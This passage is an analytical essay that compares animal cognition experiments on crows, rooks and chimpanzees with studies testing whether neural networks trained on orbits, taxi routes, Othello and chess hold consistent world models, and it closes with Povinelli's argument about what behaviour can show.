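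The crows then moved to a trap table, a flat surface with two pieces of food, one of them behind a hole. The table looks different from the tube, but in both tasks a crow that pulls food into a hole loses it. The three birds that had solved the tube also solved the table. The other three failed, as did eight more crows that had never seen the tube. Those eight crows' failure makes it unlikely that crows avoid holes from birth. Taylor notes that apes often struggle with the same transfer when they have to use tools.

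The upside-down tube test provides weaker support. Taylor counts the birds' indifference as a pass, since a crow that knew only where the hole was should have kept avoiding it. Seed and colleagues warn against reading much into this kind of result, because doing so treats the absence of a preference as evidence of understanding. With three birds, a weak preference could easily go unnoticed.

The same crows failed when given a tube with two holes, only one of which had a base. Food falls straight through a hole with no base, so an animal that understood falling should have seen that only the other hole was a trap. Taylor concludes that the birds understood abstractly how food interacts with holes and could apply this to a new apparatus, but had no concept of gravity to explain it. In terms of the two contrasts, they succeeded on (a) but showed no sign of (b).

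Taylor reports a similar pattern in a task that depends more directly on force. Von Bayern and colleagues let crows trigger a platform by pushing it with their beaks, then put the platform out of reach down a tube. The crows spontaneously dropped stones onto it. They may have understood that the platform needs a push of a certain strength, or only that something has to touch it. If they understood only that, they should choose light objects as readily as heavy ones. Neilands and colleagues tested this in 2016 with objects of two colours, with those of one colour heavy enough to trigger the platform and those of the other far too light. None of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy objects.

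Taylor finds no evidence that New Caledonian crows reason about unobservable mechanisms, but thinks it is too early to conclude that they can't. The crows appeared to work out objects' weights by watching them in a breeze, so a failure in one apparatus may not carry over to another. He proposes testing three inferences within a single apparatus: that an object is hidden, that a hidden agent or mechanism caused an effect, and that an unobservable cause such as gravity produced an effect. If a bird passed the first two tests and failed the last, the apparatus would be a less likely reason for the failure.

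### A looped rope and an untied one

*More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences* (Povinelli and Henley, 2020) reported a transfer test on the seven chimpanzees from *Folk Physics for Apes*. By then the chimpanzees were about 20 years old and expert tool users who handled ropes every day. The food sat out of reach on a sliding block with an upright peg. On some trials the chimpanzees had a hook, a kind of tool they knew well, and they got the food every time.

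On the other trials the chimpanzee handed the experimenter a rope, watched him drape it around the peg, and then had 30 seconds to get the food. In twelve trials he used a closed loop, which moves the block whether the chimpanzee pulls one side or both. In another twelve he used an untied rope of the same length, with both ends within reach. The chimpanzee has to hold both ends of this rope at once, because if it pulls only one, the rope slides off the peg without moving the food.

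All seven succeeded on every loop trial. With the untied rope, two succeeded on the first trial and one on the second. Povinelli and Henley say that five of the seven had mastered the problem within three trials, but their trial-by-trial record shows that Candy pulled a single end on her fourth trial and Apollo on his fifth. Both succeeded on every trial after that. Megan and Mindy never became reliable. Mindy was the only one who began the first trial by taking both ends, but she failed seven of the next eleven trials.

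The loop trials suggest that most of the animals had learned to grab both lengths of rope and pull, whether or not the rope required it. Over the last six trials with each rope, their first move was to take both sides of the loop 34 times out of 42, and both ends of the untied rope 33 times out of 42. An animal that understood the difference between the ropes might do this too, since taking both sides of a loop takes little extra effort, and Povinelli and Henley note that pulling one side alone often failed to move the block at first. But these first moves don't show that the animals distinguished a rope that could transmit their pull from one that couldn't.

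The best evidence of that distinction comes from Megan, one of the two poor performers by number of successes. With the loop, she took one side on all twelve trials. With the untied rope, she began by taking both ends on six of the last nine trials, though on two of those she let one end go and lost the food. Povinelli and Henley argue that even flawless performance from the first trial would not have required an idea of force.

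### A network trained on planetary orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel in AI to asking whether an animal represents force. A foundation model is a network that developers train on a broad prediction task and then adapt to other tasks. The paper asks whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also found something like Newton's law. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the geometry of their orbits. Newton explained the orbits by a force, which also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry could not address.

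They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded each system as a sequence of positions. Half of the sequences gave the positions every week and half every six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, so that a network could process positions like words. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position.

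The network predicted orbits in unseen solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that always repeats the planet's previous position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller. If good prediction on new cases were enough to show an understanding of gravity, these results would show it.

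### How the inductive-bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues then used fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a new task. A few examples can't determine the answer for every other case, so the network has to extrapolate, and the way it tends to do so is its inductive bias. Their "inductive bias probe" examines the network's behavior after fine-tuning, although the word "probe" might suggest that it reads internal activations.

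In their simplest case, a counter on a line of five positions can move left, move right or stay. From position 1, "right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right" both lead to position 2. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the network an arbitrary label for each position, using only some sequences. A network that tracks position should then give these two sequences the same label, even if fine-tuning included only one of them.

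For an input $x$, let $\phi(x)$ be the state it leads to (here, the position) and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's answer after fine-tuning on a small dataset $D$. The probe calculates two quantities over many datasets:

$$R=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$S=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

$R$ is high if the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and $S$ is high if it separates inputs with different states. Both measures are needed because a network that gave every input the same answer would have a perfect $R$ but an $S$ of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

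For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple linear functions of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. For any two points on orbits they calculated

$$\hat I(x,x')=-\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x)-\hat m_D(x'))^2\big]$$

which is close to zero when the copies give similar answers for both points. They compared this with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly and learns from the same data. If the network were extrapolating from the Newtonian state, it would treat two points alike whenever the oracle did. It often didn't. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

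### The force law that came out

Vafa and colleagues also tested force directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a larger set of about 10,000 systems. A program for symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, looked for the law behind the network's predictions. It ran on five random samples, which the researchers call galaxies.

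| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F\propto\frac{r}{1+m_2r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$ |
| 2 | $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F\propto\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| 4 | $F\propto\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $F\propto\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these is a law of gravity, and three leave out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so it could find the law when the predictions followed it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics and applied a different law to each sample.

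### What the orbit study can and can't show

The last part of that conclusion goes too far. According to the paper's appendix, the five "galaxies" are random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, with predictions from one fine-tuned network. Since the samples don't differ in kind, there is no reason to expect the network to use a separate law for each. More likely, no short formula fitted its predictions well, and the program returned a different poorly fitting one each time. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but little evidence of what the network was doing instead.

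The planets' masses also complicate the test. They varied by a factor of 10,000 in these simulations, but a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. Two planets could therefore follow the same path under very different forces, which can't be determined from their positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included the force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only distance was left to work out. But the network didn't receive those two values as part of its input. It had to store them in its parameters and connect them with the right orbit, so the test partly measures memory.

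However, two of their other tests largely avoid this problem. For our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the strongest on each planet was 1, which cancels out the masses. The network then needed only the sun's direction and the relative distance, which it could compute from the coordinates, but it still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motion carries information about the masses. They recovered the formula $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is also wrong.

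Another objection is that the network may have had a good model in other terms, such as the size, shape and orientation of an orbit's ellipse instead of masses and velocities. Kepler's geometry was enough for the training task, and the researchers generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation. Even if a network represented ellipses perfectly, linear functions of Newton's variables might be hard for it to learn from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model that the experimenter specifies in advance. The low score is therefore evidence that the network lacks Newton's model, but only weak evidence that it lacks any general model of orbits. The study is more convincing on contrast (b), which is about force, than on contrast (a).

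A model can also fail after fine-tuning even though it has the relevant knowledge. The researchers gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet around its star at 450 times, with the true strength of the force at ten of them, but didn't say that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law. Yet the models had read a great deal of physics and could certainly have stated the law. They either failed to recognise that it applied or failed to carry out the calculation across hundreds of points. If a system that knows the law can fail in this way, the smaller network's failure doesn't prove that it hasn't learned the law.

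The probe's results on Othello raise a similar doubt. A transformer trained to predict moves chose legal ones 99.9 per cent of the time. On the probe it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning Othello had not brought the network closer to using the board. But when both networks had to learn which colour had more pieces, the Othello-trained network reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the other 75.4 per cent. Across types of network, probe scores correlated with performance on new tasks like this (0.46 to 0.97, depending on the task), but the probe clearly missed something useful that the transformer had learned from Othello.

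Vafa and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the networks learned enough about the board to predict which moves are legal next. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves. After fine-tuning, the transformer separated such boards less well (0.46) than boards that allowed different moves (0.63). When they fine-tuned another type of network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves. Training on prediction typically produces this kind of knowledge. It resembles the crows' grasp of holes, which was general enough for a new apparatus but didn't extend to a hole without a base.

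The orbit network's training did not reward it for representing force, and it received only observations of planets. Newton was also trying to explain falling bodies and the tides. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered the law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but only after building Newton's laws of motion into its structure.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its unstated rules

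Unlike the orbit network, modern AI agents can act and see what happens. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, tests this ability in interactive environments without stated rules. The solver has to try actions, work out how the environment responds and what counts as success, and then use what it has learned. People can solve every environment.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37 per cent, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An April revision of its paper gave 0.50 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16 per cent by 24 July, according to the foundation's results page for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also gave a second score of 99.9 per cent.

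The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness passes observations to the model, sends the model's actions back to the environment and controls how much of the earlier record the model can still see. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models to allow like-for-like comparisons. It scored 99.9 per cent with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text available to it at any moment. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but an article in The Next Web is titled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

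Both scores can be right, because they describe different systems. Finding an unstated rule depends on remembering what earlier actions did, and a model that can no longer see its early moves may have to rediscover what they showed. Managing the record better may therefore let the model use an ability it already has. It may also help find the rule, if choosing what to keep involves judging which results matter.

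The first possibility has come up many times in animal experiments. Seed and colleagues describe how Girndt and colleagues gave chimpanzees the trap table with two rakes already in place, and the animals performed at chance over the first ten trials. When they had a single rake to place themselves, 80 per cent pulled from the correct side on the first trial. The new arrangement removed a difficulty unrelated to traps, without revealing where the trap was. Most researchers would take the better result as the fairer measure of what chimpanzees know.

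One can check this for a harness by putting a much weaker model into it. If the weak model also scores well, the harness accounts for much of the score. If it still fails, the ability depends on the stronger model, even if that model needs the harness to show it. Which score to quote depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know what a company's product can do should test it with its harness, while someone who wants to know what a model learned in training should hold the harness fixed and compare models.

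Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks can only repeat patterns from their training task. A system that solves most of a set of environments without being told the rules is adapting to new problems, which most of the rooks did not manage with designs C and D. It is less clear how new the problems were, because environments in one benchmark share a format. Developers have also been able to train models on similar environments since March, which might explain part of the rise.

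The scores also don't show what form the discovered rules take. An agent can win by learning which actions lead to which changes on the screen, which would place it with Candy and her coconut on contrast (a). To test for more than that, an experimenter could train the agent in one environment, then move it to another that looks different but shares a hidden cause, and see whether it needs fewer actions there than an agent starting fresh. This would be like moving the crows from tube to table, except that the experimenter could run as many fresh agents for comparison as they wanted.

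## Consistency across thousands of queries

An experimenter can put the same question to a trained network in thousands of ways and check whether the answers could all be true of the same world. Suppose a network gives driving directions. If drivers can only go north from a certain corner, the network should direct every driver at that corner north, whichever route they took to get there. Each driver's directions may look sensible on their own, so the experimenter has to compare them to find a contradiction.

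Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a year before the orbit study. The method applies to any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for how each move changes the state. A street map qualifies, with corners as states and turns as moves, and so does a board game.

### Two routes to one corner

The method rests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. It implies that one can sort histories into states by looking only at what may follow them. Two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same state exactly when every continuation $x$ that is possible after one is also possible after the other:

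$$s_1\sim s_2\iff \text{for every } x:\ (s_1x\text{ is valid}\iff s_2x\text{ is valid})$$

An experimenter can therefore test whether a network respects the states of a domain without looking at its activations.

A driver starts at the north-west corner of a city block where traffic runs only east and south. The driver can reach the south-east corner by going east then south, or south then east. Because both routes end at the same place, the neural network should allow the same continuations after each. If it allows a move south after one route but not the other, it has made a compression error.

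The other kind of error concerns histories that lead to different places. Suppose a driver who has only gone east is at the north-east corner, where the only way on is south, and a driver who has only gone south is at the south-west corner, where the only way on is east. "South" is possible after the first history but not after the second. If the network allows both south and north after the first history, and only east after the second, it has found the one real difference, so its distinction recall is 1. But it also wrongly treats "north" as a difference, so its distinction precision is 0.5.

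In real maps and games, two states can allow the same next move and differ only several moves later, so distinguishing them requires longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues count the shortest continuations that distinguish two states and ignore the ones the states share, which are often enormous in number.

### Legal moves without a board

They use a variant of Connect-4 to show why the more obvious test, counting legal next moves, can mislead. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is already full, so a generator that picks a column at random every time and keeps no record of the game would still make mostly legal moves.

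If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs and is full at only one of those 1,001 counts. The generator's move is therefore legal about 99.9 per cent of the time across all possible boards. It would also have a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of zero, as would any network that gives every input the same answer.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a generator identifies exactly which next moves are legal after every possible history, it must have all the rules right. The Connect-4 generator shows that near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee this.

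### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on three sets of routes, each route written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first set had 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second had 31 million shortest routes under 50 simulated traffic patterns, and the third had 91 million random walks through the streets.

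The networks produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new origin-destination pairs, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path network were the true shortest path. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, could usually identify the current intersection, but the networks scored much worse on consistency.

| | Untrained network | Shortest paths | Traffic patterns | Random walks |
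|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
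| Valid routes, 10% chance | | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

For the detours, the experimenters sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let it continue from there, always making sure it could still reach the destination. The average shortest-path route has about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of routes would have had any. Since 31 per cent of routes failed, one detour was usually enough to make this network fail.

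A detour is a fair test even though it gives the network a history unlike any in its training. If the network worked by keeping track of the current corner and the destination, that history wouldn't matter. The rest of the route would be an ordinary trip from one corner to another, which this network almost always gets right.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not otherwise be drawn. The map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random mistakes alone do not explain the network's errors.

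### How far to trust the scores

One of two Othello networks, trained by other researchers on randomly generated games, scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, which shows that a network can pass these tests. The other, trained on championship games, scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. The usual tests, which check for legal moves and probe the network for the board, had shown little difference between the two. But with detours, where each move had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced at random, 97 per cent of the first network's games were still valid, compared with only 5 per cent of the second's.

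But the compression score is very strict. For each pair of routes to the same place, the experimenters sample 30 continuations, and a single disagreement gives the pair a score of zero. If each continuation had 50 turns, a network's answers for the two routes would have to match on 1,500 turns in a row. A network whose answers matched on 99.95 per cent of turns would pass only about half the time, which is what the random-walk network scored.

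The scores also depend on what counts as "allowing" a turn, since networks give every turn some probability. The main results use a cutoff of 1 per cent. At a cutoff of 0.01 per cent, the random-walk network's compression rises to 0.79 while its distinction recall stays at 0.97. At 0.0001 per cent, compression reaches 0.99, but recall falls to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues say their conclusion holds at every cutoff, which is true if the standard is full recovery of the map, but it is much less certain how close the network came to that standard.

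Training may even have rewarded some of the inconsistency in two of the taxi networks. A route through simulated traffic contains clues about which traffic pattern produced it, so a network that predicts well should give different turns after different routes to the same corner. The same may be true of championship Othello, where an opening can reveal something about the players. Low compression would then partly reflect good prediction of behaviour rather than a poor model of the map or the board. This can't explain the failures after detours, though. Random walks contain no such clues, so the random-walk network's score is the clearest evidence of real inconsistency.

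### Language models and longer chains of events

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" describe the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. With five further statements per state, a model would score roughly that if it gave the same response after both descriptions for 73 per cent of the statements. The best of the eight models scored 0.53.

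Those models are now old, and *From Word to World* (2025) reports that newer ones are fairly good at predicting the next state of text-based simulated environments. Open models trained on records of state changes reached 98 to 99 per cent accuracy in two of these environments. But this result, like the legal-move test, measures single steps. In *World Agent* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the longer task of keeping a simulated world running, in which the consequences of each event constrain later ones. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. Chen and colleagues conclude that correct local changes do not guarantee that the whole course of events will be correctly organised.

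### Searching for an illegal move

Random sampling may miss rare contradictions, so researchers can also search for them deliberately. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) did this with chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*. They tested whether a network is sound, meaning that its top prediction for the next move is legal after any legal sequence of moves. A sound network doesn't have to predict every legal move, so the test avoids the arbitrary cutoff and doesn't penalize a network that has learned to predict only good moves.

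They trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three of the sets contained random games, and the other three contained games played by people or chess engines. Each network then played black from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games. The opponent played only legal moves, and its strongest version chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

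None of the 24 networks was sound. One of them, trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games, chose legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time in unseen games. The strongest opponent defeated it in 97.2 per cent of games, and an opponent that moved at random did so in 67.3 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity also tried adversarial detours, a method from the taxi study in which the opponent plays the legal move that the network considers least likely. Detours generally did no better than random moves, and won only 51.6 per cent of games against this network. The Othello network's excellent results under detours therefore do not prove that a directed search would find no failures.

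The 97.2 per cent includes games in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. It made an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games, which is still far more than its ordinary error rate would predict. The network made about 26 replies per game, so if each had a 0.14 per cent chance of being illegal, only about 4 per cent of games would contain an illegal move.

The distinction matters even more for the network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. When the opponent played the moves the network preferred, 28.7 per cent of games counted as failures, but only 3.0 per cent involved an illegal move. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games had ended early, usually by resignation after a blunder, so predicting an early end may be a fair guess about what people would do. Balogh and Jelasity reply that networks trained on games that never ended early also misjudged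 endings. This suggests that resignations aren't the whole problem, but predicting a resignation still doesn't break the rules of chess.

This Lichess network looked the soundest at first, with the strongest opponent winning about 39 per cent of games. When games opened with random legal moves instead of familiar ones, that figure rose to 67 per cent after 20 moves, 79 per cent after 40 and 86 per cent after 60. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had learned to stay close to the kinds of games people play, which kept it away from positions where its rules fail. In their view, it had not captured the abstract rules of chess.

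They draw the same conclusion from the sudden collapse of many networks once games ran past 150 moves, the longest in training. This evidence is weaker because networks of this design normally learn separate parameters for each place in a sequence, and those for later places would never have been trained. The networks might have failed because of the length of the record rather than the position on the board, much as the container rather than the hidden food confused the dogs.

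### No model, a partial model, or a bad readout

The networks learned something about their domains. The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly, while an untrained network scored zero. It is therefore too strong to say that the networks have no world model, at least for the random-walk network.

A network might have an accurate record of the state and make mistakes only when turning it into an answer. If the answer depended only on the state, two routes to the same corner would always produce the same answer, even if that answer was wrong. A compression error means that something else about the route also affected the answer. The error therefore can't come from a faulty readout of the state alone, but the network may still have an accurate record that competes with other influences.

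Balogh and Jelasity found signs of such competition. They used probes to read the board from their networks' activations, and looked at the illegal moves that one of their opponents had provoked. For the ordinary Lichess network, 81 per cent of those moves were also illegal on the board the probe read. In those cases, the activations held enough information to reject the move, but the network played it anyway. If a world model must help to produce behaviour, this record of the board is weak evidence of one.

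A partial model fits more of the results. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes one form it could take. The researchers gave language models descriptions of boxes and the objects moved between them, then asked what was in one box. Their probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes when the model answered, and they conclude that the model gathers information about a box only once it is asked about that box. Such a system can answer many questions correctly without drawing its answers from a single state of the world. If small changes in the history affect what it gathers, its answers will sometimes conflict.

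The taxi and chess networks also differ from one another by degree. The shortest-path network had learned little beyond the routes people would ask for. The random-walk network had learned the streets well enough to recover from most detours, but what it did at a corner still depended partly on how it had got there.

### Seven animals and a few trials

The taxi study used too many queries to be run on a crow. Its distinction test alone used 1,000 pairs of states with 30 sampled continuations each, or 30,000 continuations. Farrar, Altschul and colleagues (2020), in *Trialling Meta-Research in Comparative Cognition*, surveyed 116 experiments on animals' physical cognition and found a median sample of seven animals. In experiments where at least one animal passed, the median number that passed was three.

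The survey found better evidence for claims about individual animals than for claims about groups, where some effects were probably overestimated. The number of group results also dropped noticeably just above the usual significance threshold of $p=0.05$, which suggests that some unsuccessful experiments went unpublished. However, only 44 to 59 per cent of the papers made clearly positive claims. These figures are rough, because the search terms favoured trap-tube studies and the coders often disagreed about what counted as positive.

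More trials can make up for having few animals. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020) show this with a simulation in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*. It was based on an experiment in which seven rooks looked about 200 milliseconds longer at pictures of impossible events than at pictures of possible ones. They assumed a true difference of only 50 milliseconds. With one trial of each kind per bird, 32 per cent of the simulated experiments gave a result in the wrong direction. With 100 trials of each kind per bird, the experiments detected the difference very reliably.

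But an animal can learn over the course of 100 trials. Megan, one of the chimpanzees from the rope task, chose correctly on 80 of 100 trials while learning Povinelli's trap tube. A guessing animal would almost never do that, so the result shows beyond reasonable doubt that a chimpanzee can learn to solve this tube, but it doesn't show what she understood when she first saw it. In some memory tests, experimenters leave out the food so that its smell or sight can't guide the animal. Repeated trials would ruin these tests by teaching the animal that searching is pointless. Touchscreen studies can collect thousands of responses, but usually from highly trained animals.

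Networks can learn during a test too, if the questions share one prompt. In *From Word to World*, three worked examples in the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in a simulated science environment from 56.83 to 73.08 per cent, with no change to its parameters. Starting each question with a fresh prompt, as Beger and colleagues did, prevents a network from learning from earlier questions.

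A small version of the compression test might still be possible with animals. An experimenter could bring an apparatus to the same state in two ways, for example by moving food into a compartment directly or through another one first, and see whether the animal acts the same way both times. A difference would be hard to interpret, because the longer procedure might distract the animal or strain its memory. Matching behavior over a few trials would also be weak evidence, since the Lichess network looked consistent until someone tried unfamiliar openings.

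Thirty thousand answers from one network show a lot about that network, but it is still a single subject. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* (Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton, 2021) discusses the equivalent problem in animal studies, where small and unusual groups of animals are used to represent whole species. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network for each combination of games and training method, so they can't say how much their results would vary with different random starting parameters. Each network took between 70 minutes and 37 hours to train on one processor, so training several copies of at least the smaller ones would have been practical.

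## Can behaviour alone show a causal model?

Testing more animals or running more trials or queries helps only if some pattern of behaviour could show that an animal or a network has a causal model. Povinelli argues that no experiment of the usual kind could show this for the higher-order concepts he cares about. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that the choices of a sufficiently adaptable agent determine a causal model of its world. This conflicts with Povinelli's argument less than it seems to, because the proof requires far more behavioural data than any experiment collects, and the model it recovers need not contain anything like Povinelli's idea of force.

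### The Asymmetric Dependency Problem

The argument grew out of a dispute about whether chimpanzees understand seeing. Without practice, Povinelli's seven chimpanzees begged for food from a person who faced them rather than one who faced away. But at first they begged as often from someone with a blindfold over the eyes as from someone with a blindfold over the mouth. He concluded that they were responding to postures and faces without thinking about what anyone could see. After a lecture, a philosopher asked him whether success in the blindfold test would have shown anything more. He recalls that he "merely blinked". A chimpanzee that had only learned that people with visible eyes hand over food would also have chosen correctly.

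With Jennifer Vonk, he turned this into a general argument in 2003 and 2004, and he now calls it the Asymmetric Dependency Problem. One can set it out as four premises:

1. Higher-order representations need first-order ones. An animal can't apply an idea of force to a shove unless it can recognise shoves.
2. First-order representations don't need higher-order ones. An animal could recognise shoves, and know what usually follows them, with no idea of force.
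3. Every experiment presents its problem through things the animal can perceive. An animal that passes must therefore have first-order representations of whatever separates the right choice from the wrong one.
4. Those representations, plus what the animal knows about what follows from them, are enough to produce the right choice.

If all four are true, an animal can always pass without a higher-order representation, so passing is never unique evidence for one. Povinelli and Vonk describe one animal that predicts directly from what it perceives, and another that uses the same perceptions to infer a hidden cause, from which it makes the same prediction.

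The first three premises are hard to dispute. Povinelli supports the fourth by reporting that he has found no published experiment of this type whose results first-order representations can't explain, and he expects the same of future ones. He doesn't conclude that animals lack higher-order concepts, or that such concepts would have no effect on behaviour. His argument covers only experiments in which the animal must anticipate what someone will do or what will happen. He allows that tests of whether chimpanzees look for the reason something happened may be an exception, although he was never convinced that his own attempts at them succeeded.

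Several philosophers have tried to design experiments that get round this argument. Lurz and colleagues (2018) seated a person with their back to a chimpanzee, facing either a mirror that reflected their face or a photograph of it. In another condition, the person looked back over their shoulder. The chimpanzees begged more in the mirror and shoulder conditions than with the photograph, which Lurz and colleagues took as evidence that chimpanzees reason about seeing. Povinelli replies that a mirror image has depth and looks like a real face, so an ape that responds to realistic faces turned towards it would behave the same way. Removing every perceptible difference between the conditions wouldn't help, because even an animal that understood seeing would then have no cue for telling when the person could see it.

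### Novelty, field observations and "as if"

Experimenters often reply that their task was new to the animal, so the animal could not have relied on experience. Povinelli calls the problem with this reply the Unprincipled Titration Paradox. The task has to be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, yet unfamiliar enough that its existing knowledge can't solve it, and nobody has a rule for deciding how familiar that is. When Povinelli made this point in a lecture, the psychologist Michael Tomasello interrupted to say that his chimpanzees had never seen the transparent barriers used in the experiment. Povinelli answers that first-order representations are already abstract, so an ape that knows about barriers doesn't need to have seen these particular ones. For the same reason, he gives success on the first trial no more weight than success on the twenty-second.

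He also poses the Experimental Necessity Dilemma to experimenters who say their results are at least consistent with higher-order thought. If consistency is enough, field observations of chimpanzees had already provided the evidence and the experiments were unnecessary. If it isn't enough, the experiments don't provide the evidence either. The dilemma assumes that results which fall short of proof are equally good evidence. An inconclusive experiment can still be much better evidence than an anecdote if it makes the same result less likely under the first-order explanation.

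A further complaint, from Povinelli, is that both field and laboratory researchers slide from functional claims to representational ones, helped by vague phrases such as "causal understanding". When a chimpanzee picks a heavy stone to crack a hard nut, the functional claim is that it acts as if it knew about weight, which nearly everyone accepts. The representational claim is that a representation of weight helped to produce the choice. It is easy to make the same mistake with the theorems about AI agents.

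### Seven steps, applied to crows and a fan

Povinelli offers a seven-step method for checking whether an experiment escapes his argument. *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements* describes a good experiment to try it on. Six crows learned that dropping light objects into a dispenser brought food, and six learned the same about heavy objects. They then watched pairs of new objects, one light and one heavy, hanging from strings in front of an electric fan. When the fan was on, the light object blew about and the heavy one didn't. The crows had never handled these objects, but they touched the correct one first in 73 per cent of the experimental trials. In control trials they performed at chance.

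For a crow that had learned to use light objects, the method would go as follows.

| Step | In the fan experiment |
|---|---|
| 1. List what the animal must keep track of, without psychological terms | Two hanging objects, one of which moves when the fan is on |
| 2. Bring out hidden assumptions | Calling the objects "light" and "heavy" already describes them by weight. The crow sees movement, and in training it felt how hard things were to lift |
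| 3. Describe the measured behaviour in the same terms | Which object the crow touches first |
| 4. Describe the controls in the same terms | With the fan off, neither object moves |
| 5. List relevant past experience | Lifting the training objects, and probably a lifetime of picking things up and seeing things blow about |
| 6. Build the best argument for the higher-order concept | The moving object has little weight; objects with little weight bring food; so touch the moving one |
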